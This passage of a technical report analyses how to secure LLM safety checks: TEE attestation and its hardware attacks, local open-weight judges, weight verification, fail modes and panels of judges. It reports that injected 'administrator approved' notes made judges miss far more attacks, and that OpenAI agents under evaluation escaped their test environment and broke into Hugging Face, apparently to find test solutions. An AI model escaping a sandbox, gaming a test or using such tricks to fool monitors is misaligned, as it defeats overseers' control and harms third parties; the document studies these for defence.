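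Their lowest overhead figures may not apply to safety checks. They measured mostly long replies, and they list short replies to long prompts, the usual pattern of a safety check, among the causes of high overhead. When several GPUs read a prompt together, they send each other a lot of encrypted data. A single GPU avoids this traffic and runs the computation itself at almost full speed, so protecting a safety check adds the least overhead when its model fits on one GPU.

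### Trusting the chip maker

As Cai and colleagues acknowledge, TEEs replace trust in the provider's honesty with trust in the hardware manufacturer. According to Bicakci, this means trusting that the manufacturer keeps its signing keys safe, that its firmware isolates the TEE correctly, and that the service that checks attestations applies the right rules. A caller can't verify any of these alone. Bicakci suggests using TEEs from several manufacturers for high-stakes decisions.

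Researchers have repeatedly broken these protections since 2025. The access each attack requires determines who could use it against a caller.

| Attack | Access required | Result | Manufacturer's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap and Battering RAM (2025) | Physical access to the server | Exposed data and signing keys protected by Intel's SGX | Intel: outside the scope of its protection |
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | Physical access and control of the operating system | Extracted signing keys from Intel and AMD machines | Intel: out of scope; AMD: no fix planned |
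| Fabricked (April 2026) | Control of the host's software and firmware | Forged AMD attestations | AMD issued firmware updates |
| TDXRay (April 2026) | Control of the cloud host | Inferred private data from Intel TEEs | Intel: software inside the TEE can prevent it |
| DDRop (September 2026) | Brief physical access and control of the host | Forged Intel attestations; more limited effect on AMD | Both: outside their threat models |

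TEE.fail does the most damage to attested inference. According to The Hacker News (2025), the researchers extracted keys even from fully updated machines that counted as trusted. With such keys, they could also pass NVIDIA's GPU attestation while running models with no protection. The attack takes three minutes, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). Intel and AMD both declined to treat it as a flaw. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research does not change the company's position on physical attacks, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no mitigations.

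The DDRop attack led to the same disagreement a year later. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker could start a virtual machine with any software and make it pass Intel's attestation as a trusted one. An attacker who ran a safety check on such a machine could make it answer SAFE to chosen messages and still attach valid evidence. The parts for the attack cost $159. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that no simple software patch is possible.

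The manufacturers can reasonably say they never promised protection against someone who opens the server. But De Meulemeester and colleagues reply that customers buy these products to protect their data even from the cloud provider, whose staff can open the server. They add that access could also come through contractors, tampering during delivery or legal compulsion. For a safety check, the risk depends largely on who owns the machine. A provider with its own data centre has the physical access it needs, while a small reseller that rents protected machines from a large cloud company does not. The reseller could still extract a key from a server it owns and sign false attestations with it, unless the caller also checks which machine signed.

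Fabricked needed no physical access, so it is the more serious failure by the manufacturers' own standards. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* says it worked every time and gave a malicious host full access to the protected memory. AMD also released mitigations for a separate flaw that a malicious host could exploit, according to its *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability*. Such updates protect callers only if the callers reject attestations from machines without them.

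AMD sometimes fixes physical attacks. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists firmware updates for one that it describes as outside AMD's threat model. The TDXRay attack lets a host infer data but not change it, so it threatens privacy more than the safety check's verdicts. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) makes whoever writes the software inside the TEE responsible for defending against it.

The way callers connect to TEEs has also proved vulnerable. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden found that a client could verify a genuine server and still send its data to a compromised machine. The researchers tested seven ways of tying an attestation to a connection, and none prevented this. The affected systems named in the article are Private Processing, which Meta uses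 for WhatsApp, and Edgeless Systems' Contrast. AEGIS also depends on tying an attestation to a connection, so this research bears on its design, although the article does not mention AEGIS.

Because of these attacks, an attestation is not proof against a determined provider. It still helps with more common problems, such as undisclosed quantization, a reseller substituting a cheaper model, or an unannounced update. A provider would have to break the hardware or forge a signature to hide any of these from a complete attestation. A forged attestation would also be harder to excuse than quantization, which a provider can call an optimisation.

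### Where callers can get attested inference

Companies sell attestation at three levels, and a caller who buys the wrong one may get no evidence about the model.

| Service | Examples | What the attestation can cover |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model in a TEE | Microsoft Azure's confidential inferencing | Model, serving software and system prompt |
| Router in a TEE | OpenGradient, RedPill, Phala | The router's software |
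| Rented machine with a TEE | IBM Cloud, Google Cloud, Amazon's Nitro Enclaves | Whatever software the customer loads |

Azure's service comes closest to what a safety check needs. Bicakci describes it as a model endpoint with a public policy listing the versions of the model, software and system prompt that Microsoft has approved. He adds that Anthropic has published a technical approach to confidential inference, but this is a design rather than a service that callers can buy.

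Xie and colleagues list all three as existing attested routers and call OpenGradient's the closest to AEGIS. They criticise such routers because callers can check the attestation only after sending their text, and because the software in the TEE may change requests before passing them on. By one count, OpenGradient's router has 10,434 lines of code and AEGIS has 1,236, so OpenGradient's is also harder to audit. RedPill and Phala advertise confidential models as well as routing, so a caller should ask whether the attestation for a particular model covers its weights and the GPU, or only the router in front of it.

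A company that rents a machine with a TEE has to run the model itself. IBM offers Intel's TEEs with support for attestation, and Google offers machines that combine Intel TDX with NVIDIA H100s. The company can load an open-weight model and its own policy prompt, publish the measurement and give its users evidence about the whole check.

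## Running the safety check on one's own machines

A company that can load an open-weight model onto a rented machine can also load it onto its own. Zhou and colleagues call this private deployment when the customer controls or audits the environment, and they describe it as common in finance, healthcare and government. Running the model on one's own machines needs no cooperation from a provider, unlike signed replies, proofs and attestation. But the company has to do the provider's work itself, and the models it can run may be less accurate than the best hosted ones.

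### What local inference removes and what it leaves

With a local model, the caller controls every step between writing the policy prompt and acting on the verdict. No router reads the traffic, and no provider can swap the model, add a hidden prompt or update the weights without notice. An outage at another company doesn't stop the check. The caller sets the temperature and the seed, can read the log probabilities for each verdict, and can replay an old verdict on the same hardware and software.

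Local inference also removes the provider's content filter. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, the company investigated an intrusion into its systems. It first sent the attack logs to leading models behind commercial APIs, but the providers' filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. Hugging Face then analysed more than 17,000 logged events on its own machines with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. It advises other defenders to have a capable local model tested and ready before an incident.

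Four sources of wrong verdicts remain. The first is where the weights came from. Zhou and colleagues describe a supply-chain attacker who controls training data, model files, adapters (small add-ons that modify a model) or the code that loads them, and wants to plant a backdoor or take over the machine.

The serving software can also be faulty or malicious. The LiteLLM malware would have run just as readily on a local server, and a compiler bug like Anthropic's could affect anyone's model. A small company probably has fewer people watching for such faults than a large provider.

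Any of the operator's own staff who can edit the policy prompt, the threshold or the model file can also change verdicts. If the check guards an agent, the agent must not have write access to the machine that runs the check, or anyone who hijacks the agent can switch off the check too.

Finally, the model still makes ordinary errors. Running it on one's own machines prevents unannounced changes, but it also means that nobody else will fix those errors.

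### Open-weight safety classifiers

Several developers publish models trained specifically for safety checks. Three families show the main designs:

| Model | Developer and release | Sizes (parameters) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | Meta, April 2025 | 12 billion | "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the codes of the violated categories |
| Qwen3Guard | Alibaba, September 2025 | 0.6, 4 and 8 billion | "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe", with a category |
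| gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI, October 2025 | 20 and 120 billion | Reasoning, then a verdict in the format the caller's policy asks for |

Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard learned their categories of harm in training, so they work best when the caller's policy resembles the developer's. They are fast because they answer in a few tokens. Callers can choose how strict to be by blocking or allowing messages that Qwen3Guard gives its middle label, "controversial". One version of Qwen3Guard also judges a chatbot's answer token by token as it is written, so software can stop a harmful answer partway through.

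With gpt-oss-safeguard, the caller writes the policy and sends it with each message, so changing the policy doesn't require retraining. The model reasons before it answers, which takes more time and computation. When OpenAI released the model, it said that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can still be more accurate.

A general-purpose open model can also act as the judge if the caller gives it a policy prompt, as SafeHarness does with GPT-4o-mini.

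### Accuracy beside hosted models

Developers usually publish the scores for such classifiers themselves, using different tests. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, gave the same items to 23 judges, both open and hosted. Most of the judges rated each item's risk from 0 to 100. Of the dedicated classifiers, Ray examined Llama Guard 3 most closely, in its version with 8 billion parameters. It is one generation older than Llama Guard 4.

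Llama Guard 3 caught 85% of the violations in Ray's set of 60 tool calls and wrongly blocked 9% of the harmless calls. On items from AgentDojo, it caught only 54% of the injected instructions and wrongly blocked 10% of the legitimate tasks. Ray's explanation is that Meta trained the model to recognise harmful content, and an action can break an agent's policy without containing any. For example, a request to transfer money is harmless in itself and becomes a violation only if an attacker planted it.

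The 54% figure comes from only 35 injected instructions, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 38% to 70%. The judges also received only the instructions, without the surrounding conversation or tool output. Some of those instructions, read alone, contain no sign that an attacker wrote them. A check that includes the context could do better, provided the model can use it.

AgentHarm, a set of 176 harmful and 176 harmless agent tasks, allows a clearer comparison between local and hosted judges. Ray used one part of the data to set each judge's threshold so that it missed at most 20% of the harmful tasks, then measured the errors on the rest. AUC is the probability that the judge gives a randomly chosen harmful task a higher risk score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

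| Judge | Where it ran | AUC | Harmful tasks missed | Harmless tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Locally | 0.58 | 1% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Locally | 0.69 | 1% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Locally | 0.86 | 7% | 28% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Locally | 0.88 | 15% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Locally | 0.93 | 0% | 44% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Hosted | 0.85 | 3% | 78% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Hosted | 0.93 | 15% | 16% |
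| Command A | Hosted | 0.94 | 16% | 16% |

Gemma 2 9B missed as many harmful tasks as GPT-4o-mini and wrongly blocked four more harmless tasks in every hundred. That is a modest drawback in exchange for control, although it means 400 more interruptions a day at 10,000 harmless calls. Model size is a poor guide to accuracy here, since the 8-billion-parameter Llama did worse than a Qwen model less than half its size.

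On AgentDojo, Ray could not show that any of the other 22 judges was better than Gemma 2 9B. But the test was also too small to show that they were equal, since it could detect only differences of about 0.10 or more in AUC between a typical pair of judges. So the evidence neither establishes nor rules out that hosted judges are generally more accurate than local ones of moderate size. Most of the open models also date from 2024.

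Very small models can fail to distinguish the user's instructions from instructions in untrusted tool output. A judge that can't make this distinction can't recognise prompt injection, however much context it receives. Ray made 123 pairs of cases with identical tool calls and instructions, changing only whether the instruction came from the user or from untrusted tool output. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave the untrusted case a higher risk score in 116 pairs. The 3-billion-parameter model did so in 15 pairs and scored the other 108 equally, and the half-billion-parameter model scored all 123 pairs equally.

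Attackers can also exploit differences between judges. Ray added a 16-token note to each injected instruction claiming that an administrator had already approved it. Gemma 2 9B's miss rate rose from 23% to 80%, and Qwen2.5 32B's from 14% to 51%. Hosted models varied. Amazon's Nova Pro went from 11% to 71%, but two of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, missed no more with the note than without it. Llama 3.1 8B also seemed to resist the note, but its results on AgentHarm suggest that this is because it flags almost everything.

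Ray then had local judges screen a working agent's tool calls and attacked the agent. Without a judge, 45 of 949 attacks succeeded. The 3-billion-parameter judge cut that to 4, but it blocked 78% of the agent's tool calls, and the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. The 7-billion-parameter judge blocked 12% of calls and let 30 attacks succeed, a reduction that could be due to chance. In a separate run of 389 paired attacks, it stopped 29 that had succeeded without it, but 22 others succeeded only with the judge in place. When the judge blocks one action, the agent tries another, which may be one the attacker wanted. A caller therefore has to test a local judge with the agent running, as well as on labelled examples.

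### Checking downloaded weights

A caller who runs a model locally must make sure that the files it downloads are the ones the developer released and that loading them is safe. The steps come in this order:

1. Obtain the release from the developer's own account and verify the developer's signature, if there is one. An altered copy uploaded by someone else will fail this check. Without a signature, the caller has to rely on the account name and on the security of the site that hosts the files.
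2. Compute the hash of every file and compare it with the hash the developer published. The published hash should come from somewhere other than the download page, because an attacker who can replace the file there can probably replace the hash too. The comparison should include the small files that come with the weights. One of them is usually a template that lays out the prompt, and an edited template can add instructions to every request.
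3. Avoid formats that can run code on loading. Python's pickle format, which many older model files use, can contain commands that run as soon as software opens the file. The safetensors format holds only numbers and a description of how to arrange them. Some models also come with their own Python code. According to Hive Security, a security blog, the popular Transformers library runs that code only if the user sets an option called `trust_remote_code`. The blog also reports that attackers spread credential-stealing programs through model repositories, so the first load should take place on an isolated machine that holds no keys.
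4. Fix the versions of the model, the serving software and the numerical precision. A repository's name can point to different files next month, so the caller should request one exact revision.
5. Test the complete set-up on labelled messages before using it.
6. Keep the old version, so that the company can return to it quickly if the new one misbehaves and can rerun earlier verdicts that somebody disputes.

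Precision is easy to overlook in the fourth step. Ray ran the local judges with Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, using its default settings, which typically store each weight in about 4 bits. A caller who does the same gets the kind of quantized model that auditors try to detect at dishonest providers. This is harmless if the caller measures error rates on the quantized version, but the developer's published scores may no longer apply.

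For the fifth step, Ray gives a rule that shows how many labelled violations a test needs. Suppose the caller wants to miss at most a share $\tau$ of violations and has $n$ labelled ones, each with a risk score from the model. The caller sorts the scores from lowest to highest and blocks everything that scores at least as high as number

$$k = \lfloor (n+1)\,\tau \rfloor$$

on the list, where the brackets mean rounding down. If the labelled violations are typical of those the check will meet, it will miss no more than the chosen share on average. For a 5% target, 19 violations give $k = 1$, so the threshold is the lowest score any of them received. With 18 violations, $k$ is 0, and the only rule that meets the target is to block everything. A 1% target needs at least 99 violations. These are minimum numbers, and a threshold that rests on one or two examples will usually block far too much.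 Ray's guarantee also fails if attackers learn to disguise their violations, as the administrator's note did.

A matching hash proves that two files are identical. It cannot show whether the model judges accurately, whether the developer was honest, whether the weights contain a backdoor, or what the serving software does with the weights after loading them. In SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack*, Rohit Valia of Tumeryk recommends that companies test open models for changes in behaviour as well as flaws in the code. His company has a product to promote, an "AI trust score", but the advice is sound. The caller can run such tests with its own labelled messages.

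### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the company that runs the repository, apparently to find solutions to the test. According to Hugging Face, a malicious dataset exploited two flaws, one in a loader that ran code supplied with the data and the other involving a template in a configuration file. The third step above guards against both dangers.

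There is no evidence that the agents altered any model. In its first disclosure, on 16 July, Hugging Face said it had found no sign of tampering with public models and had verified that its container images and published packages were clean. It reached the same conclusion in a detailed reconstruction published on 27 July. Citing that reconstruction, Business Standard's *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face* reports that the agents accessed customer content in five datasets but did not affect customers' models.

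The agents could have done more harm, though. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a commentator's analysis, says that they got into a small set of source-code repositories, obtained write permissions, and read a secret object with 136 keys. It also says that Hugging Face found no unauthorised change that reached its users. That finding is based on the records that investigators examined. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its reconstruction covers about 17,600 actions it could recover.

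A caller can check whether a model file was changed without relying on the investigators. The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July, so anyone who recorded a model's hash before then can download the same revision again and compare hashes. If they match, the file is unchanged. For a file first published during those days, the caller needs a hash from the developer. The agents were looking for test solutions and had no apparent reason to alter a safety classifier, but another intruder with the same access might.

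### What local inference costs

If the messaging service's 1,000,000 daily messages average 500 tokens each, its safety check processes 500 million tokens a day, or about 5,800 a second. Traffic is uneven, so the machines should be able to handle perhaps three times the average, or about 17,400 tokens a second.

A model does roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for every token it processes, so a model with 8 billion parameters does about 16 billion operations per token. NVIDIA's H100 processor is specified to perform just under 1,000 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. If the serving software achieves 40% of that, one H100 can process nearly 25,000 tokens a second. It would be about 23% busy on average and 70% busy at the peak, but the service would still want a second one to cover repairs and updates. This estimate is based on the chip's specification, so the service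 should measure the real speed with its own prompts before buying anything.

Suppose an H100 rents for $3 an hour, and a hosted model charges only for the tokens it reads, since a one-word answer costs almost nothing. The daily costs are then as follows:

| Option | Cost per day |
|---|---|
| Hosted model at $0.15 per million tokens | $75 |
| Two rented H100s | $144 |
| Two rented H100s and a tenth of an engineer's time, at $200,000 a year | $199 |
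| Hosted model at $1 per million tokens | $500 |
| Hosted model at $3 per million tokens | $1,500 |

The local check costs about 40 cents per million tokens with the engineer's time and 29 cents without it. That is cheaper than a large hosted model but not necessarily cheaper than a small one. OpenAI launched GPT-4o-mini in 2024 at 15 cents per million input tokens, and it has offered its moderation endpoint for free. A service that now uses either would pay more for control, though at this volume the difference is little more than $100 or $200 a day.

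Volume matters because running the check locally costs almost as much when traffic is low. A service with 10,000 messages a day would pay $15 a day for the hosted model, at $3 per million tokens, but $144 a day for two rented H100s. It could use much cheaper hardware instead. Ray ran open judges with up to 32 billion parameters on a workstation with two consumer graphics cards, each with 24 gigabytes of memory. Renting a machine also means the caller must again trust an outside operator or check it through attestation.

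Adding a 1,000-token policy prompt increases each request from 500 tokens to 1,500. Because the policy is always the same, local serving software can process it once and reuse the result, while a hosted provider may still charge for it each time, often at a discount. Reasoning is harder to save on because it differs for every message. A judge that writes 200 tokens of reasoning per message generates 200 million tokens a day, which adds $120 a day at GPT-4o-mini's launch price of 60 cents per million output tokens. That is more than the cost of reading the messages. A local judge that reasons would also need more processors, since models generate text more slowly than they read it.

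### When a hosted model is still the better choice

A small local model can let through more harmful messages than a tampered endpoint would, because it makes extra errors every day. Suppose the messaging service's hosted model misses 5% of harmful messages and a local replacement misses 7%. With 1,000 harmful messages a day, the local model misses 20 more a day, or 7,300 more a year.

Let $N$ be the number of harmful messages a day, $m_L$ and $m_H$ the miss rates of the local and hosted models, and $X$ the number of extra misses on a day when something is wrong with the hosted endpoint. The local model prevents more misses than it adds if the share of such days, $p$, satisfies

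$$p > \frac{N(m_L - m_H)}{X}.$$

If something can also go wrong with the local model, $p$ is roughly the difference between the two shares.

| What goes wrong at the hosted endpoint | Extra misses per day | Days a year needed to justify the local model |
|---|---|---|
| The provider serves a model that catches only 85% | 100 | 73 |
| Every verdict comes back SAFE | 950 | 8 |
| An attacker changes the verdicts on 20 of their own messages | 19 | More than 365 |

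The first two rows depend heavily on how quickly the service notices a change in the hosted model. Chauvin and colleagues found fewer than one large change per endpoint per year, but a change can last for months if nobody tests the endpoint. If the service detects the weaker model within a week, it has 700 extra misses, a tenth of what the local model would add in a year. If it never checks, one change in the autumn is enough to make the hosted model miss more than the local one over the year. So a caller who tests a hosted endpoint regularly has less reason to replace it.

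The comparison in the last row depends on how much harm each miss does, as well as on the number of misses. If the targeted attack happens once a year, the local model prevents 19 targeted misses and adds 7,300 ordinary ones. It is worthwhile only if each targeted miss does at least 384 times as much harm as an ordinary one. That is implausible for spam or insults, but quite possible for an agent with access to a production database, where one false SAFE could do more harm than a year of minor errors. The case for local inference is therefore strongest where an attacker stands to gain a lot from a single verdict.

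The calculation should also include false alarms. If the local model wrongly flags 2% of harmless messages instead of 1%, the service gets 9,990 more false alarms a day. If the service counts 500 false alarms as equal to one missed message, that adds the equivalent of 20 misses a day and doubles every break-even figure in the table.

The result depends most on the difference in accuracy between the two models. If the local model missed 46% of harmful messages, as Llama Guard 3 did with AgentDojo's injections, it would miss 410 more a day than the hosted one. The local model would then miss fewer messages overall only if the hosted endpoint answered SAFE to everything on more than 43% of days. If the two models were equally accurate, any risk at the endpoint would favour the local one, and its only disadvantage would be cost.

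Measuring a small gap takes a lot of labelled data. If each model judged a separate sample, the service would need about 3,000 harmful messages per model for a 90% chance of detecting the difference between 5% and 7%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. It would need fewer if both models judged the same messages, because it could then look only at the ones where they disagreed. The cheapest way to collect these disagreements is to run the local model alongside the hosted one for a few weeks and have people label them.

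## Limiting what one endpoint can decide

A caller who keeps using a hosted model can design the surrounding system so that one false verdict does little harm. The first step is to decide what the software does when it gets no verdict.

### When no valid verdict arrives

An endpoint can time out, return an error or send a reply that contains no permitted word. When that happens, software that fails closed blocks the message or action, and software that fails open allows it. Software can also hold it until a verdict or a person is available.

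The hypothetical messaging service receives about 41,700 messages an hour, of which 42 are harmful. A one-hour outage would have these effects:

| Policy | Harmful messages delivered | Harmless messages blocked | Messages delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outage | 2 | 416 | 0 |
| Fail open | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| Fail closed | 0 | 41,625 | 0 |
| Hold, then check | 2 | 416 | About 41,700 |

Holding messages only delays them, provided the check can catch up. If it can process three times the average traffic, it clears the backlog within half an hour after the outage ends. People could not clear it, since reviewing 41,700 messages at 30 seconds each would take about 350 hours.

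The figure of 42 holds only if nobody takes advantage of the outage. An attacker who notices that the check has failed open can send thousands of harmful messages, and may be able to cause the failure. *Your Guardrail Is a Model Too* (tianpan.co, 2026) points out that teams often give the check much less capacity than the main model, so a surge in traffic overloads the check first. A router can also drop only the UNSAFE replies, and a caller who fails open then treats each dropped reply as SAFE.

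Retrying helps with brief faults, but it also gives such a router more chances to let a harmful message through. If the caller asks up to three times and the model judges the message afresh each time, a harmful message that normally has a 5% chance of getting through has a 14% chance, because the router needs only one mistaken SAFE.

Products differ in what they do by default when a safety check gives no usable result. Guardrails in Optimizely's Opal fail open by design, according to Optimizely's *Input guardrails FAQ*. Mend's software also continues when a check fails to run, unless the developer turns on a strict mode described in Mend's *error handling*. Acteon, a gateway for automated actions, blocks by default, and penserai's *llm guardrails* lists timeouts, unreadable replies and rate limits among the triggers. A plugin that connects the Prisma AIRS scanner to the OpenClaw agent also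 blocks by default, according to cdot65's *Fail Modes Guide*.

TrueFoundry lets customers choose how a guardrail handles violations and failed checks. It advises them to start by only logging violations, then to block violations but let requests through when the check itself fails, so that an outage at the guardrail's provider doesn't take their application down. Letting those requests through is reasonable for a chatbot but risky for an agent that can delete data. Cisco's *Fail modes* explains that DefenseClaw has one setting for its fail mode and another that makes it block when its gateway is unreachable, so a user who changes only the first may still be letting requests through during an outage. The surest way to check is to disconnect the endpoint and see whether requests still go through.

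### Second opinions and shared mistakes

A second model can catch what the first one misses. If each misses a share $p$ of harmful messages and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the share that both miss is

$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p).$$

With $p = 5\%$, two independent checks both miss 0.25%. With a correlation of 0.5, they both miss about 2.6%, ten times as many.

If the service blocks a message when either check flags it, false alarms rise from 1% to about 2% when the checks are independent. With a correlation of 0.5, they rise only to about 1.5%, because the two checks flag many of the same harmless messages. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) found this effect by combining the separate refusals of several jailbreak defences, which try to stop prompts that get around a model's safety training. For 60% of harmless prompts, at least one defence refused, compared with a predicted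 81% if the defences were independent and 39% if they were perfectly correlated. But this benefit of correlation disappeared when the defences were tested running together.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured shared misses in the setting closest to a safety check on an agent. Four LLM judges assessed 560 actions that they should have blocked, such as deleting a production database. Two Claude judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. If their errors had been independent, 1.1% of the actions would have got past both judges, but 5.2% did.

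Yang tested GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek judges as well as Claude judges and found no clear advantage in mixing companies. The results for GPT-5.5 depended on how Yang counted its "review" answers, which pass the decision to a person. If "review" counts as a catch, GPT-5.5 missed only 1.4% of the actions, and its errors had a correlation of 0.15 to 0.25 with those of the Claude judges. If it counts as a miss, GPT-5.5 missed 9.8% and the correlation was at least 0.33. The lower figures apply only if someone reviews the actions that the judge passes on.

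Studies of other tasks give similar correlations. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used LLM judges to validate product labels, measured a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine judges from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine votes carried about as much information as two independent ones. The majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. On a second set of sentences, the majority was right 77.7% of the time, and the best judge 84.2%. Kohli deliberately included many sentences that people disagree about, so clear-cut safety cases might produce less correlation.

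If these correlations hold for a check that misses 5%, adding a model from another company would reduce misses to about 2%. That is a worthwhile gain, but misses would fall to 0.25% if the two models' errors were independent.

A different brand name doesn't guarantee a different model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that a Google model and one from Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had disclosed a connection. Checking how confident models are may not reveal the errors they share. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models were confident in some of the same wrong answers to a small sample of science questions.

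All these figures cover only the models' own errors. Against tampering, how the request reaches the second model matters more than how that model was trained. If both requests go through one router, its operator can rewrite both replies. If the second request goes directly to another provider or to a local model, an attacker who controls the first endpoint still faces a check that misses 5%, so about 1 of the attacker's 20 messages gets through instead of all 20.

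### One compromised member

With three checks, the caller can block when any one flags a problem or only when a majority do. The table assumes that honest checks err independently, each with a 5% miss rate and a 1% false-alarm rate.

| Third check | Any objection blocks: misses | Any objection blocks: false alarms | Majority decides: misses | Majority decides: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
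| Honest | 0.01% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 0.03% |
| Always answers SAFE | 0.25% | 2.0% | 9.8% | 0.01% |
| Always answers UNSAFE | 0% | 100% | 0.25% | 2.0% |

When any objection blocks a message, a compromised member can't get a message through alone, but it can block any message. Under majority voting, it can do neither alone. However, if it always answers SAFE, the software blocks a message only when both honest checks object. The panel then misses 9.8% of harmful messages, almost twice as many as a single honest check. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two honest checks, it still misses 7.4%, compared with 2.6% when any objection blocks.

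The better rule therefore depends on which mistake does more harm. One UNSAFE verdict should be enough to stop an agent from deleting data. A majority is safer for suspending a user's account, because one false UNSAFE verdict should not be enough to lock someone out.

### Semantic Quorum Assurance

*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) presents a panel for agents that manage cloud infrastructure. In the paper's example, an agent that needs disk space deletes a folder called "active" without realising that it holds the database's only usable backups. The command is valid and the agent has permission to run it, so ordinary access controls let it through.

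In their June 2026 design, a change goes through five steps:

1. The agent submits the exact change, the conditions that must still hold afterwards, and a record of the evidence behind its decision.
2. Control software scores the possible consequences from 0 to 1.
3. It selects a panel of validators, which are models with assigned roles such as security auditor or database administrator. In the experiments, panels had two, four or seven members, with more for riskier changes.
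4. Each validator judges the change in an isolated environment, where it cannot alter the infrastructure, and signs its vote.
5. A separate gate verifies the votes and makes the change only if they meet the approval rule.

The consequence score is

$$R = 1 - (1 - R_{\text{base}})(1 - \eta U), \qquad R_{\text{base}} = \max(BP,\ \gamma I,\ \lambda D).$$

$B$ is the share of the infrastructure affected, $P$ the level of privilege required, $I$ how irreversible the change is, $D$ how sensitive the data are, and $U$ how incomplete or stale the evidence is. The operator sets $\gamma$, $\lambda$ and $\eta$. Taking the maximum instead of an average lets an irreversible deletion score high even if the data are not sensitive.

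The gate requires

$$\sum_{i \text{ approves}} w_i c_i \ge \tau(R),$$

where $w_i$ reflects validator $i$'s record in the relevant field and $c_i$ is its confidence, which the control software calibrates against past accuracy. The threshold $\tau$ rises with the consequence score. A confident rejection from a validator in a critical role blocks the change whatever the total.

He and Yu deal with correlated failures when they choose the panel. The software estimates the correlation between each pair of validators from past cases and excludes any pair whose correlation exceeds a limit, with stricter limits for riskier changes. If it cannot form a suitable panel, it rejects the change or refers it to someone else.

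Each signature covers the vote, the confidence, the reason, the validator's identity and role, and hashes of the proposed change and the evidence. It also covers a counter that advances as the infrastructure changes, so nobody can reuse an old approval. The gate itself determines which validators belong on the panel, so a compromised vote-counter cannot pick more favorable ones.

These signatures come from the validator software on the caller's side, not from the model providers. If an endpoint returns a false SAFE, the validator will sign it. The validators also reach outside models through one local proxy, so an attacker who controlled that proxy could alter every reply before the validators signed it. The design limits the power of one endpoint but leaves the proxy as a single point of failure.

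He and Yu tested the design on invented scenarios that they generated from templates:

| Method | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| The agent reviews its own change | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Panel using one compact model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Full design | 0.3% | 3.1% |
| Full design without diversity requirements | 6.9% | 4.0% |
| Full design without vetoes | 3.7% | 2.6% |

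The 0.3% is about two approvals in 600 runs on 120 unsafe scenarios. An agent that reviews its own work is a weak baseline, and a panel of only the compact model may have done badly partly because that model is less capable. The drop from 6.9% to 0.3% is better evidence for diversity because only the diversity requirements changed.

He and Yu also simulated stronger correlation by resampling the validators' results. Unsafe approvals rose from 0.1% at zero correlation to 0.8% at 0.5 and 8.4% at 1. Other researchers measured correlations between companies of mostly 0.3 to 0.4, which would put the rate below 1%. But He and Yu concede that pairwise correlations can miss cases where three or more validators fail together.

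The median check took between 1.45 and 4.12 seconds and cost from $0.0048 for a low-risk change to $0.080 for a high-risk one. Even at the lowest price, the messaging service would pay $4,800 a day. The design better suits an agent that makes a few hundred consequential changes a day.

### Rules that no verdict can override

Ordinary code can enforce some limits without a model. Ray uses the example of an assistant that sends emails and payments. Code can add up the day's transfers to each recipient and refuse any that would exceed a cap, and it can refuse to send anything after the user revokes access. A SAFE verdict should not override either limit. But enforcing a ban on emailing personal information to unapproved recipients still requires a fallible judge to recognise personal information.

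Ray also proves which rules a gate can exactly enforce when it must decide before an irreversible action. The gate must be able to tell, from the actions so far and the proposed one, whether allowing it would break the rule. It can't enforce "every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation" because it has to allow the payment before it knows whether the confirmation will come.

Fixed rules also complement a model better than a second model does. In Yang's tests, a set of 174 text patterns missed 13.4% of the dangerous actions, while one of the two Claude judges missed 10.5%. Together, the rules and that judge missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent. The two Claude judges together missed four times as many.

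The rules were much weaker on unfamiliar material, missing 52.9% of dangerous actions in a set about cloud systems and software deployment. Adding cloud rules lowered the rules' miss rate but caught none of the dangerous actions that panels of three judges had missed. Nobody in these tests tried to evade the rules, and the policy gate that Liu and colleagues tested against malicious routers failed once attackers designed commands to evade it. Rules that limit consequences, such as the amount of a payment or the number of files an agent may delete, are harder to evade than rules that look for suspicious text.

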